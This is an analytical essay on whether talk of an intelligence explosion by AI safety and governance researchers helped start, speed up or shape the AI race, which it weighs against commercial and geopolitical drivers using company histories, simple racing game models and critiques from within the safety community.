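# Does AI safety researchers' talk of an intelligence explosion matter to an AI race already driven by commerce?

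## The charge against intelligence-explosion framing, and the reply

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Computer scientists have long speculated about one. More recently, researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm, and in AI governance, who study the laws and institutions that might manage it, have published advice on how governments should prepare. Critics accuse these researchers of feeding a race to build advanced AI. Defenders answer that companies, investors and rival governments would be racing anyway. Many people on both sides dislike the race but disagree about what drives it.

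### What the researchers describe

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems that can do research add to a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on r, the returns to research effort, which reflects both the growth of the automated workforce and the rising difficulty of finding further improvements. Progress fades if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

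Chan and colleagues take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from earlier work on three branches of AI research. At those levels, they calculate that AI progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half if all AI research were automated and nothing else slowed progress. That last condition is a large assumption, because experiments use scarce computing power, training runs can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion.

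*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) extends the idea from AI to technology in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the years after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In their version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later.

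Chan and colleagues want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, partly to stop any one actor gaining extreme power. Neither paper urges anyone to hurry. Critics object to the framing, which presents AI policy as preparation for an intelligence explosion and often implies that whoever gets there first gains a lasting lead. China's top economic planning body has instead compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. An official who thinks of AI as similar to electricity will ask how to spread it, while one who expects an explosion is more likely to ask who will be first.

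### The charge

Put as a chain of causes, the charge goes like this:

1. Researchers describe a sudden leap in capability, which begins when AI takes over AI research.
2. Readers infer that a lead of a few months, unimportant while progress is steady, could become enormous during the leap.
3. They conclude that there is a prize for the first to arrive, and a penalty for everyone else.
4. Company heads and officials who believe this spend more, test less and resist rules that might slow them down.
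5. Their rivals watch them hurry, and hurry too.

The prize is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, a level of advantage sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". People who favour racing tend to choose milder words. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority".

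Without an intelligence explosion, winning an AI race would not gain a country much. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Their pioneers got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and today every developed country has all three. A country two years behind in ordinary AI has slightly worse AI. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. On this account, AI would be like them only if it crossed a threshold and then improved itself without limit. Americans could then go to sleep with China six months ahead and wake to find that it had fusion power and starships. So it makes sense for critics to single out the intelligence explosion rather than enthusiasm about AI in general, because the explosion is what would make a lead decisive.

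Some of the researchers accept much of this reasoning. Chan and colleagues write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could push rivals towards pre-emptive action. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that even the possibility of one country taking over the world could set off an arms race and an intense security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. The paper also reports doubts that superintelligence would bring such dominance. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligent attacker would struggle against countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear deterrent, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. These doubts do little to weaken the charge, because people race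 if they believe dominance is possible, whether or not it is.

Critics disagree about whom to blame. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* faults doomsday talk in general, arguing that the spectre of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI development by restricting the hardware it needs. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) criticises the people who warn of human extinction, counting them among the industry's biggest champions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who himself works on the risks of the most advanced AI, calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage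 a "dangerous fiction". According to Transformer, he considers it dangerous partly because people who act on the story may make it come true.

### The reply

AI is a general-purpose technology whose value comes from wide use across an economy over decades. Companies that can sell it, investors who expect them to, and governments that fear falling behind would therefore have enough reason to hurry even if no one had talked about an intelligence explosion. On this view, the race was coming anyway, and if the researchers had stayed silent, there would have been fewer warnings about it.

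Some critics of the race supply evidence for the reply. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* attributes talk of a US–China arms race since the mid-2010s mainly to people with industry motives, who used it to resist regulation. In an early case reported by Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. His argument does not depend on AI improving itself.

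### Companies and states

"The AI race" can mean two different contests. In the company race, AI developers compete to build and sell more capable systems sooner than each other. In the state race, governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete for advantage in AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly distinguishes a corporate race from a military one. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars mostly prefer "technology race" to "arms race" as a label for the overall competition because AI has broad uses and is not a weapon system, though they agree that a technology race could include an arms race in military AI.

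The race between companies is easy to see. Chan and colleagues note that the leading developers are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A race between states is harder to identify, especially a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, find that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies", which use fears of Chinese AGI to justify it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubted that anybody was racing to AGI yet, noting that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers were releasing many frontier models with open weights, free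 for others to download. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still say that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

These sources overlap a good deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote both of the last two papers (the later one with Rendall), and for China they rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article. However, the China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment and Brookings whom Transformer quotes reach similar conclusions. The finding seems sound for government plans, but several Chinese companies have announced AGI ambitions of their own.

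### Race talk, racing, and reasons to race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race, a distinction that much of the later argument ignores. These risks include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites the paper and adds that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

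The distinction splits the charge in two. Someone can hold that intelligence-explosion talk does harm by making cooperation look naive, without claiming that it caused any company to be founded or any data centre to be built. The first claim is much easier to defend. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought, in a paper dated November 2017, that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, since industry groups were already competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. Some racing was therefore under way before most of the current policy writing on intelligence explosions appeared, though not before Bostrom's book.

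Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions mistakenly playing hard at chess in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. Likewise, the fact that many people are building AI as fast as they can does not establish that speed is their best move, even on selfish grounds. She also imagines rival cities each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates, anxious to get one inside before its enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters to Grace because people use the race to excuse two things: doing great harm to others for the sake of speed, and giving up on coordination because the other side will never stop. Both excuses require incentives that really do reward racing.

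How much talk can matter also depends on the incentives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, with stated uncertainty, that the incentives between states favour racing only if the opponent also races. If so, each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other, and a confident story that the race is inevitable could be enough to start one. Talk can also change beliefs about the prize by persuading people that coming second means losing everything. The reply would be stronger if racing were each side's best move whatever the other did, because a few papers about intelligence explosions would then change little.

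### Whose talk counts

The strength of the charge depends on who counts as an "AI safety researcher". The narrowest definition covers governance researchers such as MacAskill and Moorhouse. The wider safety community is also divided. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* separates people who think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first from people who want nobody to race for it. The charge fits the first group far better than the second.

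Another part of the charge is that such writing influenced lab leaders. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds that the early writings of Amodei and of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game. That is evidence of what they believed, but it doesn't show whether they learned it from safety writers.

The widest group is the investors and officials who reuse the ideas for their own purposes. The day after attending Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents politicians who invoke the race against China to argue for light regulation at home. Some people in this group accept the whole argument. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*,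 describes a belief in Washington that the first to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, so maximum acceleration is the only rational course. Others keep the word "race" but reject the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

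Some people belong to more than one circle. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read 2024 essay urging the United States to outbuild China. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

If only the governance authors count, the charge is the modest one that some books and papers shifted some decisions. If the lab leaders count too, the charge is serious, because it covers the founding and strategy of firms at the front of the company race. If the borrowers also count, it covers most of the race talk in Washington, but much of that talk doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and some of it comes from opponents of AI safety. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay against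 safety regulation. A critic who uses that essay as evidence against Bostrom has to show how the idea got from Bostrom to Andreessen.

### Four questions in place of one

"Would the race have happened anyway?" combines the questions of whether there is a race, when it began, how intense it is and what form it takes. The following sections treat these separately, because a cause can strongly affect one and barely affect another.

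*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talks to Bostrom or to the founders of the leading laboratories, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Language models still appear, but years later, as dull infrastructure inside cloud companies. They handle help-desk queues and procurement emails, and nobody talks about general intelligence. Investment starts slowly and then surges, and the ending is more explosive than the one we face, with less attention to safety. The essay concedes that "none of this is evidence", and a gentler ending would have been just as easy to invent. Still, if something like this history were true, defenders would be right that competition was coming, and critics would be right that safety writers brought it forward and gave it its present character.

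Form is the easiest of the four to overlook. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese developers, in the words of the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, are "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Both are competing hard, but only the American contest has a finishing line, which the idea of an intelligence explosion would supply.

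## The case that commerce and national rivalry would have produced the race anyway

People who reject the charge usually begin by arguing that the race looks ordinary. Economists have modelled research races between companies since at least 1979, and the early models needed no motive beyond each firm's wish to finish first (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Defenders of the safety researchers see ordinary pressures in AI too. Executives fear losing customers, staff and platforms to a faster rival. Investors fund companies that show visible progress, and that money pays for more progress. Governments want growth and military strength from any technology as widely useful as electricity.

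### Customers, staff and platforms

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red". Grant and Metz explained in the New York Times at the time that Google was alarmed because digital advertising had brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue the year before, and a chatbot that answers a question outright gives people less reason to click on an advertisement. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disrupted the work of numerous groups inside the company. Google moved teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products, aiming for a conference the following May. Pichai also called the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

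Moving Trust and Safety staff onto product launches looks a lot like the haste that critics blame on intelligence-explosion talk, but the reported motive in this case was search revenue.

Microsoft's executives had been anxious for longer. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about the gap between Microsoft and Google in training AI models. The email thread, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that Microsoft had needed about six months to copy BERT-large, a Google language model, even with Google's design to work from. He added that BERT-like models had just lifted Google Search by ten percentage points on one question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and that Gmail's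 auto-complete was "getting scarily good". Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year, as Confino (2024) reports in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*.

Three years later, in April 2022, Nadella was preparing a further $10 billion for OpenAI and worrying about the partnership. "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft", he wrote in an email quoted by People Matters. IBM had brought Microsoft into its personal computer business in the 1980s, and Microsoft emerged as the stronger company. Nadella's fear was about platforms, the software on which everyone else has to build. GeekWire, reporting his testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, adds that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it took scarce computing power away from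 its own AI teams.

When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described "a new race" in search, the largest category of software. Google held about 93 per cent of that market and Bing slightly over 3 per cent. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) quotes him saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." His wish to win some of Google's customers did not depend on a theory of superintelligence.

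Staff can leave faster than customers. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Nadella worried that Altman or members of his team would join Google or start a competitor, according to testimony reported by the Wall Street Journal and relayed by Redmondmag (2026). By December 2025 dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, or for Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Researchers want to work where the progress is, so a laboratory that looks slow risks losing the people who could speed it up. Meta's choice of name suggests that the idea of superintelligence itself has some appeal to recruits, so it is hard to treat the contest for talent as purely commercial.

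Google's reaction to ChatGPT is good evidence of how a company responds to a rival's move, but weaker evidence of why the rival moved. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, and its researchers had developed the technology at the heart of ChatGPT. But chatbots suited its advertising business badly and still gave false or offensive answers. Managers at the richest competitor therefore had commercial reasons to hold back, and they did so until a smaller company with less to lose released its chatbot.

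In September 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). A delay that short would make OpenAI's launch a minor cause. However, Pichai has an interest in making Google seem nearly ready, and Google might not have reached that point so soon without OpenAI to worry about. Scott's 2019 email is also evidence for both sides. His practical complaints were about Google products, so he would have had most of them without OpenAI. But what struck him about OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain was "the scale of their ambition", which auto-complete in Gmail does not explain.

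### Investors

When a company demonstrates an impressive model, investors value the company more highly. It can then raise money on better terms to buy computing power and hire researchers for its next model. A rival that skips a round of this competition has to explain why to its own shareholders. Each step is ordinary finance, and once the cycle has started, it can continue without anyone involved holding a view about where AI will end up.

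Investors can punish a company within days for seeming slow in AI. In February 2023 Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in a promotional video, and the company's market value fell by more than $100 billion. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, wrote that investors were now worried about Google's AI efforts and about the defence of its existing "bread-and-butter dominant search business".

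By December 2025 the two companies had reversed positions. Google's Gemini 3 had come out to strong reviews, and Altman declared a "code red", moving resources to ChatGPT and delaying other projects, including OpenAI's plans for advertising. Goldman points out that the company was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed growing subscription revenue to satisfy its investors. Altman put off advertising income to protect the product that the next funding round depended on.

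The weak point in the loop is that it amplifies whatever investors believe, whether they expect a large software market or expect the first company to build superintelligence to take everything. Graylin argues that belief in a decisive strategic advantage is behind hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments, though he also says its loudest promoters are AI laboratories and their investors, who have a commercial interest in light regulation and public money. Microsoft's reasoning in January 2023 was more conventional. A memo to its board projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative $13 billion in OpenAI, about seven times the outlay, with a footnote under which the return could roughly double within four years. Nadella confirmed the figures in court and said the return could just as easily have been zero. The memo describes a risky bet with a large potential return, a kind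 of bet companies made before there were AI safety researchers.

### States

Governments competed over technology long before they had AI policies. In the 1980s American policymakers feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economic power, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund (Wellisz 2024). In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union competed in space, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* notes that neither gained much from it. The Soviets put the first human in space and the Americans reached the Moon, but both then gave up sending people any further for decades. Evidently, states will race hard for prizes well short of world domination.

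Wellisz was reviewing *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding thinks a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power through diffusion, meaning its spread across the whole economy, and that the advantage goes to the country that adopts it widely before its rivals do. He rejects the usual account of past industrial revolutions, in which a country overtakes others by dominating innovation in leading sectors, such as textiles and steam engines in the first industrial revolution. According to a New Yorker review quoted by the book's publisher, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries usually credited with making the United States the leading economy.

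Ding's theory gives governments a solid reason to push AI for decades, with no end point. But it also makes being first to invent a poor predictor of success, so a government that took Ding's advice would focus on spreading AI and worry less about which country had the best model this year. A race to the frontier therefore needs officials who believe something else. The reply can still point to the leading-sector theory, which is an old and widely accepted reason to want to be first. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, used an argument of this type when he told an Axios audience in 2025 that whoever wins "ends up building the AI rails for the world". Owning that kind of platform is worth a great deal even if AI never improves itself.

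The theory also explains why countries with little chance of being first take part. The AI Now Institute describes a spread of "AI nationalisms", government programmes to support domestic developers, attract AI investment and build national infrastructure that does not depend on American firms. These aims are sensible for a country that expects to use AI for a long time and would rather not rent all of it from abroad.

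Military demand for AI does not depend on an intelligence explosion either, and it does not always require the newest model. Graylin cites reports that American planners prepared operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Anthropic's Claude, partly because certification could not keep up with new releases. An armed force that can test and deploy a decent model quickly may be better off than one with a better model still under review. That is a reason to race for military AI, but gives little reason to race towards superintelligence.

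China provides the clearest case of competition without talk of an intelligence explosion, and companies drive that competition more than the state's plans do. Graylin describes Chinese developers that compete with one another "just to survive" far more than they coordinate against the United States. Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to bring customers to its cloud service, DeepSeek did so to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside developers to build on its products. According to Graylin, neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025. He has spent decades in the technology business in China and argues for a softer American policy, so he has reasons to stress commerce. He accepts that the Chinese state can steer these firms when it sees vital interests at stake.

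### Another rival, another reason

OpenAI is an awkward case for the defenders. Musk helped found it as a counterweight to DeepMind, after Bostrom and other safety writers had helped persuade him that AI would matter enormously. Some people interested in AI safety accept all of this but argue that it made little difference in the long run.

The argument is roughly that AI was going to become a huge business whether or not anyone saw it coming, and that in a market economy several firms were very likely to compete to build the most powerful version. People like to think well of themselves, so the founders of any challenger would have announced a worthy purpose, such as stopping a monopolist from controlling the technology. Wealthy backers like Musk might have needed a different pitch, but somebody would have written one. On this view, the safety community helped create OpenAI but wasn't necessary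 to it, and competition between firms to build AGI was the default path. Some people add that, since a race was coming anyway, it was lucky that one of the leading companies had at least thought about safety.

The case depends mostly on the claim that a rival would have appeared. Microsoft's fear of Google in 2019 supports this claim, because a company that rich and that worried would surely have done something. But in his 2026 testimony, Nadella described OpenAI as a fledgling laboratory that no one else was willing to fund. He was defending Microsoft's conduct in a lawsuit and had good reason to stress the risk it took. Still, if he was even half right, not many investors were waiting to fund a second DeepMind.

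The argument also includes a large concession, that the race might have come on a different timeline. A competitor that appeared five years later would leave five more years for safety research, and those years matter to the people making the charge. It is also much easier to call the race the default path now that it has happened.

### A game with two firms

A simple model shows how far commerce alone can drive a race, and where a belief in superintelligence starts to matter. Two firms share a market worth 10. If both develop at the same speed, they get 5 each. If one is faster, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Going fast reduces a firm's earnings by c, which covers what it gives up for speed, including extra computing power, higher salaries and products released before they are ready. The table shows what a firm earns from each choice.

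| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm goes slow | 5 | 2 |
| Firm goes fast | 8 − c | 5 − c |

If the rival goes slow, a firm that goes fast earns 8 − c instead of 5, a gain of 3 − c. If the rival goes fast, a firm that goes fast earns 5 − c instead of 2, which is also a gain of 3 − c. So a firm should go fast whenever c is below 3, whatever its rival does.

At c = 2, both firms race and each gets 3, though each would have got 5 if both had gone slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each player's best move leaves both worse off than if both had held back. This is the simplest form of the reply to the critics, because the game includes no superintelligence and no prize for finishing first. Neither firm can escape the dilemma by refusing to believe in superintelligence.

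If there is also a prize, W, for being first to superintelligence, the faster firm takes it all, and firms that tie split it equally. Against a slow rival, a firm earns 8 − c + W by going fast and 5 + W/2 by going slow. Against a fast rival, it earns 5 − c + W/2 by going fast and 2 by going slow. Either way, the gain from speed is now 3 − c + W/2.

At c = 4, the market alone does not justify speed, because the gain without a prize is −1. Both firms hold back unless W is greater than 2. W is what executives believe the prize is worth to them, discounted for their doubts, so it can be large even if they are sceptical. For an executive who sees a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 30, W is 3, which is enough to start a race that the market would not have started. In general, belief in the prize changes the decision when W exceeds 2(c − 3). At c = 10, W would have to exceed 14, which is more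 than the whole market.

So belief in the prize decides whether firms race only where commercial incentives are too weak on their own. But it strengthens the incentive everywhere, which matters because real firms also choose how fast to go. Suppose each firm can choose any speed s from 0 upwards, market share and the prize shift in proportion to the difference in speed, and speed costs cs², so that each increase costs more than the last. The best speed with a prize of W is then (3 + W/2)/2c. At c = 2, it is 0.75 with no prize and 1 with a prize of 2, a third faster, though both firms were already racing. Even if the race would have existed anyway, the talk may therefore have made it faster.

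The number 3 is invented, and so is the assumption that it stays the same whatever the rival does. Researchers who study racing often make similar assumptions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses an earlier game by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose in each round between a safe option that moves them 1 step forward and an unsafe one that moves them 1.5 steps. The unsafe option earns more in every round whatever the other company does. Its only drawback comes at the end, when the accumulated risk may wipe out everything the company has earned. Games like this show what follows if speed is profitable, but evidence that it is has to come from real markets. By the end of 2023, Nadella himself was calling his challenge to Google "exuberance", as The Decoder reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). The size of the commercial prize is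 also a matter of belief, and people can exaggerate it without being influenced by philosophers.

### Danger and the next round

The game leaves out disaster, the subject of most safety writing. Suppose a disaster would hurt both firms, and each firm's expected loss from it is d if either goes fast. A firm facing a slow rival can avoid that loss by going slowly too, so its gain from speed falls to 3 − c − d. A firm facing a fast rival bears the danger whatever it does, so its gain is still 3 − c. With c = 2 and d = 2, the gain is −1 against a slow rival and 1 against a fast one. Each firm then does best by matching the other, so either mutual restraint or a race can last.

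Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern in a much fuller model in *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and advancing the technology risks ending both firms' profits permanently. When that risk is low compared with the profits from going further, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops.

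Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. It measures danger by how far the leading firm has moved ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. Although the model has no prize for arriving first, racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible, and at high risk only restraint is an equilibrium. If racing together raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half their top speed, the paper's formula implies that both do better by racing from the edge of safety than by restraint until the danger of racing is equivalent to a constant 5 per cent annual chance of disaster. Below that level, self-interested firms would race even if no one had talked about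 an intelligence explosion.

These models add to the reply because the literature on intelligence explosions describes a danger as well as a prize. A reader who takes both seriously has a higher W, for the prize, and a higher d, for the danger. In the small game with c = 2 and d = 2, restraint survives while W is below 2 and collapses above it. Whether the literature encourages racing depends on which of the two its readers absorb. The prize and the danger don't influence a firm equally, because it can hope to win the prize alone but needs other firms to hold back too if it is to avoid the disaster.

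Graylin objects that this kind of reasoning treats the contest as a single round, when rivals watch each other and meet again. Repetition does make restraint easier. If the plain market game at c = 2 is repeated, and each firm will race permanently once the other does, a firm that races first earns 6 instead of 5 once, then 3 instead of 5 in every later round. Restraint is more profitable if the firm values a dollar of next year's profit at more than a third of a dollar today, which most firms do.

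The critics have a point that a one-round game leaves out. Rivals keep a truce because they can punish cheating in the next round, but if one of them wins a decisive prize, there may be no next round. People who believe in such a prize have less reason to keep a truce, even in a market where restraint could otherwise have lasted.

Defenders can answer that the truce was never likely. It requires few competitors, no newcomers and a way to see what others are doing, but AI companies keep their most capable systems in-house for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding internal progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rivals respond.

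Company heads say they would like a truce. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said "I think so". Amodei agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. We can't tell from these answers whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or in the version with a shared disaster, because in both games everyone does better if everyone slows down.

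### Spending far ahead of revenue

The most obvious objection to the reply is the scale of the spending. Critics say ordinary technology companies rarely spend this far ahead of what they earn, and in 2025 Axios described the United States as committing untold billions to a technology with an "unproven business model". In terms of the game, c looks far too large for a market to justify, so something like W must be making up the difference. If so, the idea of an intelligence explosion has been driving spending on data centres.

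Defenders reply that spending ahead of revenue is common when a new general-purpose technology arrives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity, the car and the internet. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises their view as saying that new technologies normally create bubbles, winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies. Investors who expect one or two firms to dominate a huge market will accept years of losses to back the right one. On this view, the heavy spending is a reason to worry about a crash, but it is little evidence of what the spenders think about superintelligence.

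An expected monopoly enters the game exactly as W does, as a prize that goes to the faster firm and is split in a tie. This counts against the claim that only an explosion could explain such sums, but it does not establish that the explosion had no part in them. An investor hoping to own the next Google and an investor hoping to own the first superintelligence might invest the same amount, and many probably hope for both, so the size of the spending cannot show which hope motivated it. Evidence of the reasons investors gave one another before the money moved could, particularly in documents they did not expect outsiders to read.

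## The case that the framing started, hastened or shaped the race

Some of the harshest accounts of how safety ideas affected the AI industry come from people who spent years spreading those ideas. They accept that customers and investors drive the companies now, but argue that people worried about superintelligence built the leading ones and so started a race that business would have started much later. Other writers think the safety movement mainly changed when the race began and what form it takes. Still others agree that words drive the race, but blame the words of executives.

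### Safety ideas and the leading laboratories

In January 2023, Oliver Habryka explained on his office's Slack why he was closing the office, which had provided desks in Berkeley since August 2021 for people working on threats to human survival. Between 500 and 600 people had used it. His organisation, Lightcone, also runs LessWrong, an online forum that carried much of the early writing on AI risk. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reprints his messages.

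He had come to doubt that helping this community grow was good for the world. He thought that ideas about AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as had the rationality community around LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He believed this had made advanced AI arrive much sooner. He would feel better about a world without any of the three companies, though he was "quite uncertain".

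Habryka worried about talk of alignment as well as about the companies. In a message he first wrote in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, he said one of the main effects of such talk was to get people excited about AGI and keen to race towards it, and learning about the danger did not seem to slow anyone down.

Habryka also suspected that safety researchers' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had removed an obstacle to commercial use of AI, caused a huge rise in investment and perhaps set off an arms race between Microsoft and Google. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give the kind people prefer. He made this guess shortly before Nadella announced his "new race" in search. If he was right, Google's alarm at ChatGPT was a commercial reaction to a product that safety researchers had helped make marketable.

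*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a 2026 post by the blogger henryaj, restates the case. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, whom henryaj counts as early effective altruists, helped invent RLHF. A small group of effective altruists also worked out the scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably as they grow. In henryaj's view, nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without the scaling laws. The post quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for one language model. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually.

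The physicist Leo Szilard is henryaj's model of how to behave. Szilard first kept quiet about the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to do the same. He pushed the US government towards a bomb only when he thought Germany was building one. According to henryaj, the AI researchers skipped the quiet stage, although it wasn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on language models. But silence works only while everyone who could make the discovery keeps silent too, and by 2019 Google had a language model good enough to frighten Microsoft. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway.

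A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI DeepMind Anthropic etc should shut down* argues that the founders of the big laboratories were "believers" who pursued AGI when the term was taboo among AI researchers and the work went against the profit motive. The contributor thinks that if the three companies closed, the vision might die as abandoned start-up ideas do, and business would reach AGI by a less direct route, perhaps a few decades later. The argument relies on a sharp distinction between working towards AGI and merely scaling up language models, which the contributor expected to be mostly safe. That distinction is now less clear, because the leading laboratories built their most capable systems by developing language models further.

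These people disagree widely about the size of the effect. In the comments under *Shutting down the Lightcone Offices*, someone asked whether Habryka meant that the community had sped up AGI by more than a decade. The person who replied put the chance of that at about 3 per cent, because hardware would soon have become cheap enough for someone to try. Another commenter, "very angry about what happened", estimated five years. Neither showed a calculation, and both figures are informed people's guesses about how AI would have developed without the community.

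Habryka identified the main difficulty himself. People concerned about AI risk have done a large share of the work towards AGI, but that could be because the community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and might have worked on AI anyway. He thought this explanation less likely but did not say why. His account is hard to weigh because, although criticising his own work counts in his favour, someone who has spent years building a movement can easily overrate its importance, whether he is proud or ashamed of it.

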